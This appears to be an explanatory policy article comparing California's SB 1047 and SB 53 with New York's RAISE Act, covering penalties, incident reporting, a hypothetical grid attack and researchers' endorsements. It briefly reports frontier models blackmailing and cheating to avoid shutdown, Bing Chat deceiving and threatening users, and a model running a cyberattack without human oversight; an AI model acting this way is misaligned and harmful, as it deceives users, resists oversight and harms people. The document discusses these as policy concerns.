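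RAISE as passed prohibited these companies from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included internal use, except for development, evaluation and legal compliance. Companies also had to put appropriate safeguards in place to prevent such a risk. A court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would have faced much the same questions as in a negligence case, although the text does not use the phrase "reasonable care".

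Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. It had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If a criminal had used the model to cause the harm, the state could hold the developer responsible only if all of the following were true:

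- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The criminal's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities.
- A different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

This test addressed one of the main complaints about SB 1047, that a developer might have to pay for misuse it could not have predicted.

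A company had to publish a redacted safety protocol and give state officials a nearly complete version on request. It had to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, including a theft of model weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. SB 1047 would have set the same maximums for the cheapest model it covered, but it would have allowed $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train.

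The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as passed, did not require audits or protect whistleblowers. An earlier print included a section on employees' rights and mentioned an audit report, but both were removed before the final vote.

### What changed before the RAISE Act became law?

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She presented the agreed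 changes as clarifications.

The amending text, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the bill's operative provisions. It removed the bar on release, the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, and the attorney general's power under the act to seek a court order. It also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

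RAISE as signed uses SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and large frontier developer, and it requires the same kinds of framework and transparency report. It is stricter in a few places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework. They must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, while California allows 15 days. They must also report on internal use every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule, whereas in California developers can set a reasonable schedule themselves.

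New York will also have a dedicated regulator, an office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers will pay for the office, and every two years they must file a disclosure statement with their owners' names and contact details or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. They may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The statement serves as registration and does not have to show that the model is safe.

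The office can write regulations, and the law specifically allows it to consider requiring more reports and publications, including information after an incident. It could therefore make New York's disclosure rules tougher than California's without a new vote in the legislature. But the law does not allow it to block a model for being dangerous. From 2028, it must publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the law.

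### How do the four texts compare?

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm | None, but large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Bar on release | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None based on risk |
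| Audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Disclosure | Redacted protocol and audit report, with full versions for the attorney general on request | Framework, report on each new model, confidential summaries on internal use | Redacted protocol, with a fuller version for the state on request | As in SB 53, plus a statement of ownership |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
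| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees who work on risk | No provision | No provision |
| Maximum penalties | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Compensation | Attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages | None under the act | None under the act | None under the act |

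SB 53 and the RAISE Act omit several smaller parts of SB 1047. Neither requires developers to be able to shut down their models, or cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. SB 1047 would also have let a state agency update the computing thresholds, with the approval of a new nine-member board. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations until the legislature changes it.

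### What could each state do about a $1.2 billion attack?

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model using $200 million of computing power and more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer has promised to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks, but it skips the tests to meet a release date. Criminals then use the model to attack a regional power grid, causing $1.2 billion in property damage but hurting nobody. The model's help was essential to the attack, and the criminals could not have found it elsewhere.

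The result depends partly on whether the criminals carry out the attack themselves, following the model's precise instructions, or give the model a goal and let it do the rest without meaningful human oversight.

**SB 1047** would have treated both versions as critical harm. Before the attack, the attorney general would have received a senior officer's signed assessment of the risks, and could have demanded the full safety protocol and the auditor's report. If the evidence showed an unreasonable risk, the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release. After the attack, the company would have had 72 hours to report it. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million, or 10% of the cost of the computing power. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which would have been 60 times the maximum penalty if a court had awarded the full loss. The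 bill does not specify how that money would have reached the grid's owners or other victims.

**SB 53** gives the state much weaker powers. Before the attack, California could read the published framework, the transparency report and the confidential summaries on internal use. If the state learned that the company had skipped tests promised in its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but the act provides no way to stop the release. After the attack, the penalty for the skipped tests would still be at most $1 million, less than a thousandth of the damage. A false statement about the tests could bring a second penalty of up to $1 million.

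Under SB 53, the company would have to report the attack within 15 days only if the model had run it. If the criminals ran it themselves, the attack would not meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk, and the company would probably not have to report it. The July 8 text would have covered both cases, because its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

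**RAISE as passed** had the same gap. Its ban on release covered the danger that a model would run such an attack by itself, but not that it would advise human hackers. In the scenario where the model ran the attack, New York's attorney general could have demanded a nearly complete copy of the company's safety protocol beforehand and asked a court to block the release. After the attack, the company would have had 72 hours to report it and could have faced a penalty of $10 million for a first violation. Because criminals had used the model, the state would also have had to show that their conduct was foreseeable and that the company could reasonably have prevented the harm. The company's failure to run the skipped tests would have helped to prove that it could have prevented the harm. The state could not have sought damages under the act.

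**RAISE as signed** leads to almost the same result as SB 53. The company would have 72 hours to report an attack the model had run, and the penalty for a first violation would be at most $1 million. New York's new office could ask for more information afterward if it had written a regulation requiring companies to provide it.

SB 1047 would have applied in the same way if the damage were $600 million, because its threshold was $500 million. The maximum penalty would still have been $20 million, since it depended on the cost of training, but damages could have reached $600 million before any punitive award. The other three texts set the threshold at $1 billion. Under SB 53 and RAISE as signed, the company would probably not have to report the attack even if the model had carried it out.

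But even with the lower damage figure, the company would still be responsible for what it did before the attack, because developers have to assess what could foreseeably happen. If the attack could easily have cost more than $1 billion and an alert engineer kept the damage to $600 million, the company would still have broken the promise in its framework, and the state could still seek a penalty. Under RAISE as passed, releasing the model might still have been illegal.

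### What can victims still claim under ordinary tort law?

The RAISE Act, like SB 53, leaves existing rights to sue in place, so the grid's owner could sue the developer for negligence and claim the full $1.2 billion. The thresholds in the two acts would not matter in that suit. The owner could also sue if the damage were $600 million, or if human hackers had run the attack.

The new laws could help the owner prove breach and causation. The company's published promise to test for cyberattack abilities would be evidence that a sensible developer runs such tests and that the criminals' misuse was foreseeable. But neither act makes failing to follow a framework negligent in itself, and New York's gives victims no right to sue over a violation. The New York law also expressly allows the developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the damage.

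A victim may have trouble finding out what the company knew. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests, so the grid's owner could not use one to learn that the developer had reported a similar incident six months earlier. SB 1047 would also have kept some documents confidential, but it would have required developers to publish audit reports, which might have revealed the skipped tests.

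Neither act includes SB 1047's ban on contracts that shift liability to customers, so a developer can still try to make a business customer pay the damages. The two acts, like SB 1047, don't require developers to carry insurance. For a company with annual revenue just above $500 million, a $1.2 billion judgment would exceed two years' revenue, and the victims might never collect most of it.

If Ramakrishnan was right that SB 1047's duty of care mostly restated existing law, the victims lost less in the veto than the table suggests. They can still bring the claim, but they have no public official to bring it for them. The bill's bar on release is harder to replace, because victims can sue for negligence over the damage to the grid only after the attack.

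## Which researchers backed the narrower bills, and what did they say the bills would do?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported both SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025, before legislators cut important provisions from each bill. They endorsed SB 53 two months before its text was final. The version of the RAISE Act they supported still barred unreasonably risky releases, a ban that the December rewrite removed. Their endorsements therefore don't show what they thought of the final laws.

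### Which text did each supporter endorse?

On July 9, 2025, Wiener announced the amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill, and Encode AI published supporters' statements the same day. Hinton said he had devoted his life to advancing AI, but that its risks "could threaten us all". He called greater transparency about how companies address safety concerns "an important step towards addressing those risks". Bengio cited recent evidence that frontier models can blackmail and cheat, for example to avoid being shut down. He said that by advancing SB 53, California could keep supporting cutting-edge AI while "taking a step towards addressing these severe and potentially irreversible harms".

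Both statements are only a few sentences long. Neither man mentioned audits, penalties or liability, and Bengio did not name any provision of the bill. Hinton said he valued transparency but did not explain how it would reduce the risks. The detailed arguments came from the bill's sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

The sponsors argued for the bill in an August 7 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which Encode AI (2025) published. Most of the 34 signatories came from advocacy groups, research organizations and startups. They supported the July 17 version, which required outside audits from 2030 and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. Neither provision is in the final act. In September, after legislators had removed the audits, Stuart Russell urged Newsom to sign the bill, so he was endorsing the weaker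 version.

In July 2025, nearly 40 experts urged New York Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, according to the Brooklyn Eagle. On November 17, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, listed Hinton and Bengio among the act's supporters. Its release described the ban on risky models and the higher penalties in the version the legislature passed. The experts who wrote in July could not have been endorsing the later rewrite, because Hochul and the legislators did not agree on it until December, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the amending bill to January 6, 2026.

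| Supporters | Date in 2025 | Text they supported | Relevant provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | July 9 | SB 53, as announced that day | Published safety protocols and incident reports, but no audits |
| Nearly 40 experts | July | RAISE as passed | Bar on unreasonably risky releases |
| Encode AI's coalition | August 7 | SB 53, July 17 version | Disclosure, with outside audits from 2030 |
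| Russell | September | SB 53, final version | Disclosure and a duty to follow the published framework, but no audits |
| Hinton and Bengio, according to the Tech Oversight Project | November 17 | RAISE as passed | Bar on unreasonably risky releases |

By November, Hinton and Bengio had publicly supported both a bill that could have stopped a release and one that could not. Observers at the time noticed how closely the New York bill resembled the one Newsom had vetoed. *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the New York bill "the new SB 1047".

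### Who signed in both years?

Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, was the only person to sign both the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* in 2024 and the coalition's letter for SB 53 in 2025. Russell directed the center when he signed the "bare minimum" letter. The small overlap is weak evidence of a collapse in academic support, because the 2024 signatories were academics acting in a personal capacity, while those in 2025 signed on behalf of organizations. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all supported SB 53 in 2025 but did not sign the coalition's letter.

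The two groups also had less obvious links. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed in 2024 under their university titles. In 2025, Alexandra Tsalidis signed in support of SB 53 for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and Aguirre had helped found. Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, signed in 2025 as general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53.

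Some AI safety researchers who signed the 2025 letter had not signed the academics' 2024 letter, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if the models are untrustworthy. They worked outside universities, so not signing the academics' letter does not mean they opposed SB 1047. The coalition also included California's labor federation, an ironworkers' council and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. These groups added political support for SB 53 but no further expert opinion about the risks.

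Lawrence Lessig and Gary Marcus signed the academics' letter in 2024, but neither appears in Encode's July release or on the coalition's letter. Their absence is weak evidence about their views, especially for Lessig, who signed the 2025 letter for SB 813.

The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 and explained the new bill's requirements at length, without urging readers to support or oppose it. The earlier *AI Safety Newsletter #57*, on New York's RAISE Act, was also mainly descriptive, though it predicted that the bill would be the country's most significant state AI law if Hochul signed it.

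Supporters of SB 53 could also draw on the work of a prominent opponent of SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li was one of three leaders of the Working Group, whose report the coalition called the foundation of the bill. The coalition acknowledged that the report did not endorse any specific legislation, so Li's role does not make her a supporter of SB 53. But the sponsors could still argue that they were following the advice of experts Newsom had chosen. The Center for AI Safety reported that the AI company Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* had described a similar pattern, in which people who had opposed the broader 2024 bill came to support the narrower SB 813.

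### What did supporters expect disclosure to show?

Hinton wanted the public to know how companies were addressing safety concerns. In Encode's July release, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project similarly promised "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". The Encode AI coalition wanted something more specific: for companies to describe their models' risks, the measures they took against those risks, and how the two were related, because the Working Group had called this the basis for understanding how a developer manages risk.

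The coalition also wanted companies to publish the results of tests done before release. It quoted two reasons from the Working Group: test results are an early sign of how a model may affect society, and people may treat them as assurances of safety even when they shouldn't.

The second reason makes the test method as important as the result. If a company announces only that its model passed a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, most readers will assume the model is safe. If the company also describes the test, a biologist may notice that the testers asked only simple questions and never tried to get around the model's safeguards. Under SB 53, the biologist could spot this problem only if the company's summary included enough detail.

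The coalition hoped that companies would also justify their decisions. It quoted the Working Group on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and said that one clause of SB 53 was based on this idea. It probably meant the requirement, which legislators later dropped, that a company publish its reasons for releasing a model despite a catastrophic risk.

### Would the bills turn promises into duties?

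The academics who supported SB 1047 had argued that safety testing should not be optional. In 2025 the sponsors of both bills took up this argument, but Hinton and Bengio did not mention it in their July statements. Encode AI said that SB 53 would write into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, made the same case for New York's RAISE bill, noting that many large companies had promised to write safety plans but no law required them to.

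The coalition told the Appropriations Committee that SB 53's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That was a good answer to complaints about cost, but if every developer already does more than the bill requires, the bill matters only if one of them would otherwise stop.

Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly, explained in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* why a company might cut back on testing. He described a company that spends six months testing a model while its rival spends three. The rival releases first and takes some of the market, so the careful company cuts its next round of testing to three months, and later rounds to two and then one. Bores wrote that no company wants its model to cause harm, but those that take longer to be safe lose out to faster competitors.

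SB 53 would do little to stop this. A company that promises six months of testing in its framework must keep that promise, but it can cut this to three months if it publishes and justifies the change. Its customers and employees would learn about the cut, and some might object. But a rival that promised three months from the start would not have broken any promise. RAISE as passed would have handled this better, because it would have barred both companies from releasing a model while it posed an unreasonable risk, however little testing they had promised.

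Bores compared his bill to New York's data security laws, which require companies that hold consumers' data to take reasonable security measures and to notify the state and affected customers of a breach. The attorney general can sue companies that don't take those measures. Bores thought the laws had worked because the state enforced a minimum. The comparison fits RAISE as passed, which also combined a minimum standard with a duty to report. The signed law still requires incident reports but replaces the minimum standard with a duty to follow a plan the company writes itself. A data security law built that way would punish a bank for breaking its own password policy but would not require the policy to be good.

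### What did supporters hope to learn from incidents and employees?

Supporters gave two reasons for making companies report incidents. The Encode AI coalition said that SB 53 would help gather evidence about dangers such as AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, for which the Working Group considered the evidence "unclear but growing". The bill would require developers to report serious incidents and let members of the public report them too. The Working Group thought this combination would produce the most evidence. The Center for AI Safety said that governments need to hear about incidents so that they can step in before a catastrophe.

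SB 53 as signed serves the first purpose better than the second, because a developer doesn't have to report stolen model weights until someone has been hurt. Gounardes gave the theft of a dangerous model as his example of an incident that companies would have to disclose under RAISE as passed.

SB 53 provides for early warning of deceptive behavior by frontier models, one of Bengio's concerns. But it exempts tests designed to provoke such behavior, so the state would have to learn about those results from the company's published risk assessments.

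Bengio and colleagues had endorsed whistleblower protection more strongly than any other provision of SB 1047. In 2025 the sponsors made the case for it. The coalition cited the Working Group's observation that an employee may see something plainly dangerous that breaks company policy but no law. For example, managers might skip a test that only the company's internal rules required. An ordinary whistleblower law might not protect an employee who reported this, because skipping the test was not illegal. SB 53 closes that gap for employees who work on catastrophic risk.

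The Center for AI Safety pointed out that SB 53 would also protect the company's other employees. The bill's disclosure and reporting duties would now be law, so California's general whistleblower law would cover any employee who reported a breach. The attorney general will publish an anonymized summary of whistleblowers' reports each year.

New York's sponsors made similar promises before their bill passed. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, Bores and Gounardes said that RAISE "protects whistleblowers who sound the alarm about dangerous development". Bores also stressed the importance of outside audits in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The legislature dropped both provisions before the final vote, so people who supported the bill because of those claims would have been disappointed by June.

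### Could two states set a national standard?

Supporters also hoped that one state's law would influence other governments. Encode, which had campaigned against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules, presented SB 53 in its July release as a chance to act now that the moratorium had failed. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action wanted the state to move while national leaders "dither". Bengio was less explicit, but said California was "uniquely positioned" to support AI and address its dangers together.

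Bengio and his co-signatories had already written in 2024 that good federal rules would be best, but that Congress was gridlocked and California could lead on AI as it had on clean energy and consumer privacy. After Newsom signed SB 53, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* argued that California and New York together could create a "de facto national standard". The largest developers do business in both states, so a rule that applied in both would reach nearly all of them.

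A shared standard requires the two states to agree, however, and in September 2025 only New York's bill would have barred the release of some models. New York later adopted most of California's wording, which made a national standard more likely but also weaker. The Center for AI Safety explained that SB 53 also lets California's emergency office allow companies to follow a federal incident reporting rule instead of California's, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

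California and New York were also copying each other on public computing, which had little to do with catastrophe. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for universities and startups, which the coalition compared to one that New York was already building. Li had complained in 2024 that academics had far less computing power than companies did. CalCompute could help, but only if the legislature paid for it, a condition the coalition mentioned to reassure the Appropriations Committee about the bill's cost.

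### What limits did the supporters admit?

Hinton and Bengio both called SB 53 a "step", but researchers had described the stronger SB 1047 in almost the same way. Bengio and colleagues called it an "important and reasonable first step", and signers of the longer academic letter called it "a solid step forward". The word therefore shows only that they did not think either bill was enough, not that SB 53 in particular was less than they wanted.

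In 2024, Hinton and Bengio told lawmakers that companies should be accountable for reducing the risks, and warned against removing SB 1047's basic measures. In July 2025, neither said whether SB 53 met their earlier minimum. But they were quoted supporting the bill in its sponsor's press release, where they were unlikely to list its defects, so their silence does not show that they saw none.

The sponsors acknowledged that SB 53 imposed no general duty to be safe, but they presented this as a strength. The coalition wrote that the bill did not prescribe technical standards and "simply requires companies to be transparent about the approaches they are using". Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur quoted in Encode's release, thought reporting and whistleblower rules could "deter egregious practices without interfering with innovation". He said people who disagreed about AI policy could agree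 on this. The Center for AI Safety was more blunt about what had been lost, contrasting SB 1047's specific controls with a bill that required only transparency.

Neither Encode's July release nor the coalition's letter mentions compensation for victims. Wiener's office was the clearest on this, saying that the bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI. The coalition discussed money only in terms of the state's budget, arguing that a civil penalty won by the attorney general would more than cover the cost of the measure. That was plausible when the maximum penalty was $10 million. It is less certain now that the maximum is $1 million, because a long case against a rich company could cost the state much of that.

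### How did supporters answer critics who found the bills too heavy?

Industry groups focused their opposition on RAISE, which had more provisions they disliked. Writing for NetChoice, a technology trade association, Hedger (2025) asked Hochul to reject the bill. He complained in his letter of June 17, 2025, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, that it would "misplace liability on developers" and add to a patchwork of state rules. RAISE as passed gave victims no new right to sue, so NetChoice's liability complaint was about developers having to answer to the state for harm that other people might do with their models. This was also the main dispute about SB 1047.

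Bores and his allies partly answered the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. He agreed that Congress should set the standard, but said states had to act until it did. This justifies having state laws, but it doesn't explain why New York's should differ from California's. He also thought companies needed an enforceable minimum, which California had not provided, and this is a better reason for the difference.

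The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, said that RAISE would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called some of its definitions too broad or unclear and saw a "real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer. The bill's sponsors replied that it applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. That is a strong answer for ordinary startups. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the duties would also have passed to anyone who bought the full intellectual property rights to a covered model, but a company that can afford those rights is unlikely to be small. The sponsors' reply did not address Clark's complaint about unclear definitions, which would have affected large companies too.

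Some academics thought RAISE went too far. Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to New York's legislative leaders on behalf of open-source developers, nonprofits and academic experts, warning that the bill would undermine the state's position as a center of AI innovation. RAISE exempted accredited colleges engaged in academic research, which protected professors who trained their own models. But if the bar on risky releases made large companies more cautious, the exemption would not help professors who relied on those companies' open models. Supporters of SB 1047 had faced the same objection a year earlier and accepted that some models might be too dangerous to publish.

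Bores could more easily answer the claim that legislators had rushed. He told Tech Brew (2025) that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024, received their edits, and produced another version that December. The companies therefore had about ten months to comment before the legislature voted.

Opponents also claimed that developers could not comply. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, replied in August that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had already agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI, and so could accept New York's rules too. This argument is persuasive about safety plans and incident reports but less so about the bar on release, because a company willing to follow a code of practice may still fear that a New York court would judge a risk differently from its own engineers. Bores also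 noted that Wall Street had not moved to Delaware after New York adopted cybersecurity rules for financial institutions in 2017. Those rules covered a different industry, but they show that companies will accept considerable regulation to stay in a valuable market.

### How did they answer critics who found the bills too weak?

In the forum post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, one supporter preferred RAISE to SB 53 because of the companies it covered. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that does not plan to earn revenue soon, might train a frontier model and still fall below SB 53's revenue threshold. RAISE as passed had no such threshold, so it could have covered the company if it deployed the model. The supporter also praised RAISE's intellectual property rule, which would have stopped a developer from avoiding the law by training a model in one company and moving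 it to another. The December rewrite added California's revenue threshold, so RAISE might also miss a company like Safe Superintelligence.

On December 12 more than 150 New York parents asked Hochul to sign RAISE as the legislature had passed it. Their letter, organized by the Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether, said some of them had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. Hochul signed the bill a week later, after securing the rewrite. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article from The Verge, described the new version as much more favorable to technology companies. But on December 20 the Tech Oversight Project called the law a "key victory" in an announcement that did not mention that Hochul had rejected the parents' request.

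Gounardes and Bores defended the compromise by comparing it with California's law. Their release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), listed the new regulatory office, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the more detailed safety plans. It also said the law "increases fines to $3 million" for repeat violations, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. The bill they passed in June would have allowed $30 million.

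## What policy reasons were there for starting with transparency?

Some researchers and policy analysts argued for disclosure mostly on its merits, whether or not a liability bill could pass. Their arguments mix three claims: that transparency is better than liability, that it should come first so lawmakers know enough to write stricter rules later, and that liability depends on it because courts need records to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Someone who believes either of the last two claims may still want another SB 1047, while someone who believes only the first has no reason to.

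### Why a critic and a supporter of SB 1047 agreed

Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, had criticized SB 1047. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April after losing hope that it would handle advanced AI responsibly, had supported it. Within weeks of the veto they made four joint proposals in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), while noting that they still disagreed about the bill:

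- **New capabilities.** A company would tell the public when it first saw a model reach a major new level of ability, as the company's own safety plan defined it. It could keep its methods secret, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- **Training goals.** Companies would publish the documents that describe how they want their models to behave, so that users could tell intended behavior from a fault.
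- **Safety cases.** Companies would publish, with redactions, their reasons for believing that their models would not cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve these.
- **Whistleblowers.** Employees would get roughly the protections in the final text of SB 1047, which both men considered close to ideal.

Legislators could make each proposal law, or companies could adopt it voluntarily.

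Ball and Kokotajlo could agree on transparency because neither claimed to know where AI was going. They wrote that some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expected machines more capable than people. The leading companies said they wanted democratic decisions about AI, but voters could hardly debate systems they didn't know existed. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws, which Ball, as a critic of regulation, had most reason to fear, or fail to act when it needed to, which was closer to Kokotajlo's worry.

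Both men also feared that advanced AI would concentrate power. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about their article, Kokotajlo cited Google's Gemini, whose hidden instructions had made it put racially diverse people into pictures even when users didn't want them. He found this silly at the time, but thought hidden instructions would be frightening if everyone came to rely on AI advisers whose agenda only a few people at one company knew. Disclosure can help with this danger. SB 1047's liability for catastrophes would have done little about it, since a hidden agenda need not kill anyone or destroy $500 million of property.

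Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on starting with a transparency law but not on whether another law should follow. Ball doubted that anyone could write good rules for the next few years, and thought companies should largely govern themselves while better information improved their incentives. Kokotajlo wanted government to take decisions away from the companies. If lawmakers could require only one thing, he would choose transparency, because it "sets the stage for more competent weighty regulations."

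Their article also called transparency "lower-downside" than other rules. If AI turned out to be mostly harmless, the public would have lost little by asking companies to explain themselves. They added that transparency was more likely to win wide support. That is a political reason, but the point about downside would hold even if any bill could pass.

### Does a lack of evidence justify waiting?

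When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Lofgren had already complained that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell answered in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from getting it. Casper and Hadfield-Menell, both at MIT, had signed the academics' letter for SB 1047 in 2024.

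They argued that a legislature that waits for outsiders to prove a danger may wait a long time, because the proof may be in a company's files. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but did not publish a report on what caused them. Such a report would have helped other researchers but embarrassed the company.

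Casper and colleagues also thought that the available evidence was biased toward some risks. Researchers can measure a model's score on a test more easily than its effect on society. There is no data on a disaster that has never happened, and a run of successes can make people careless, which Casper and colleagues believed had happened before the Challenger space shuttle exploded. Many AI researchers work for the companies that regulation would affect, or receive funding from them.

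They then distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They conceded that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but argued that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

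Lawmakers may not know whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If it couldn't, banning its release would be a serious mistake. Requiring the company to test the model and report the results is useful because nobody knows the answer. The company loses some time and money if the tests find nothing, but if they find a danger, lawmakers have a much better case for a ban.

Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for process regulation. Governments could require developers to register their largest models, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, and document their security and shutdown procedures. Other goals covered incident reports and whistleblowers, which SB 53 later addressed. By their count, the European Union had wholly or partly met 14 of the goals as of February 2025, while the United States had met one, by creating an AI safety institute.

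SB 1047 contained both substantive rules and process rules. The bar on unreasonably risky releases was substantive, so the evidence argument gives legislators some reason to postpone it. The yearly audits, published protocols and incident reports were process rules. The immaturity of the science was a reason to keep the audits rather than drop them, since outside experts are one of the main ways to improve the science. The duty of reasonable care is harder to classify, because it concerns how a company works but would have let a court decide that the company should never have released a model.

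In response to the objection that the 15 goals would burden developers, Casper and colleagues said that paperwork usually costs less than restrictions on products, and that the big developers had already promised to do the most expensive things on the list, such as risk assessments. They accepted a second objection, that disclosure could lead to heavier regulation and more lawsuits, but said this would happen only if the information persuaded people. Companies can reasonably dislike that prospect, but legislatures have no good reason to shield voters from information that might change their minds.

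Casper and colleagues directed some of their criticism at a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Ion Stoica of Berkeley and 14 others called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues feared that companies would use this standard as an excuse for delay. They also pointed out that five of the article's 17 authors, including Li and Stoica, had undisclosed ties to companies.

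By July 2025 the two sides were closer. Li and Stoica had been among the best-known academic opponents of SB 1047, but they and Bommasani were now among 20 academics who recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. This time, Li and Stoica declared their business interests. The group acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to avoid regulation. It was more cautious about testing, which it wanted governments to encourage rather than require.

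### What did the Working Group learn from history?

The fullest case for disclosure came from the Working Group that Newsom convened after the veto. Li led it with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bommasani and Scott Singer were the lead writers. Joseph Gonzalez, one of the lead signatories asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, was a senior adviser. Reviewers of the March draft included Bengio and Lessig, who had called the bill the bare minimum, and Stoica, who had opposed it.

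Reviewers of the draft did not necessarily agree with it, and the final report of June 17 took no position on any bill. But opponents of SB 1047 had a large part in writing the report, which favored public disclosure and independent checks. They had not lost a fight over liability, so they did not need transparency as a substitute.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws lessons from three earlier cases. One is the internet, which its builders designed for a small community of trusted users, although academics were already warning about security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm that compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained. The report concludes that early design choices are hard to undo, so governments should act while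 a technology is young.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that earlier disclosure by tobacco companies would have let smokers make better choices and spared the companies much of the litigation they later faced. The companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful, and paid for campaigns to make the public doubt it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a mild one-line warning on each pack. Companies had lobbied for that warning and against stronger ones, including a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on cigarettes. In 1998, the four largest companies settled lawsuits with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

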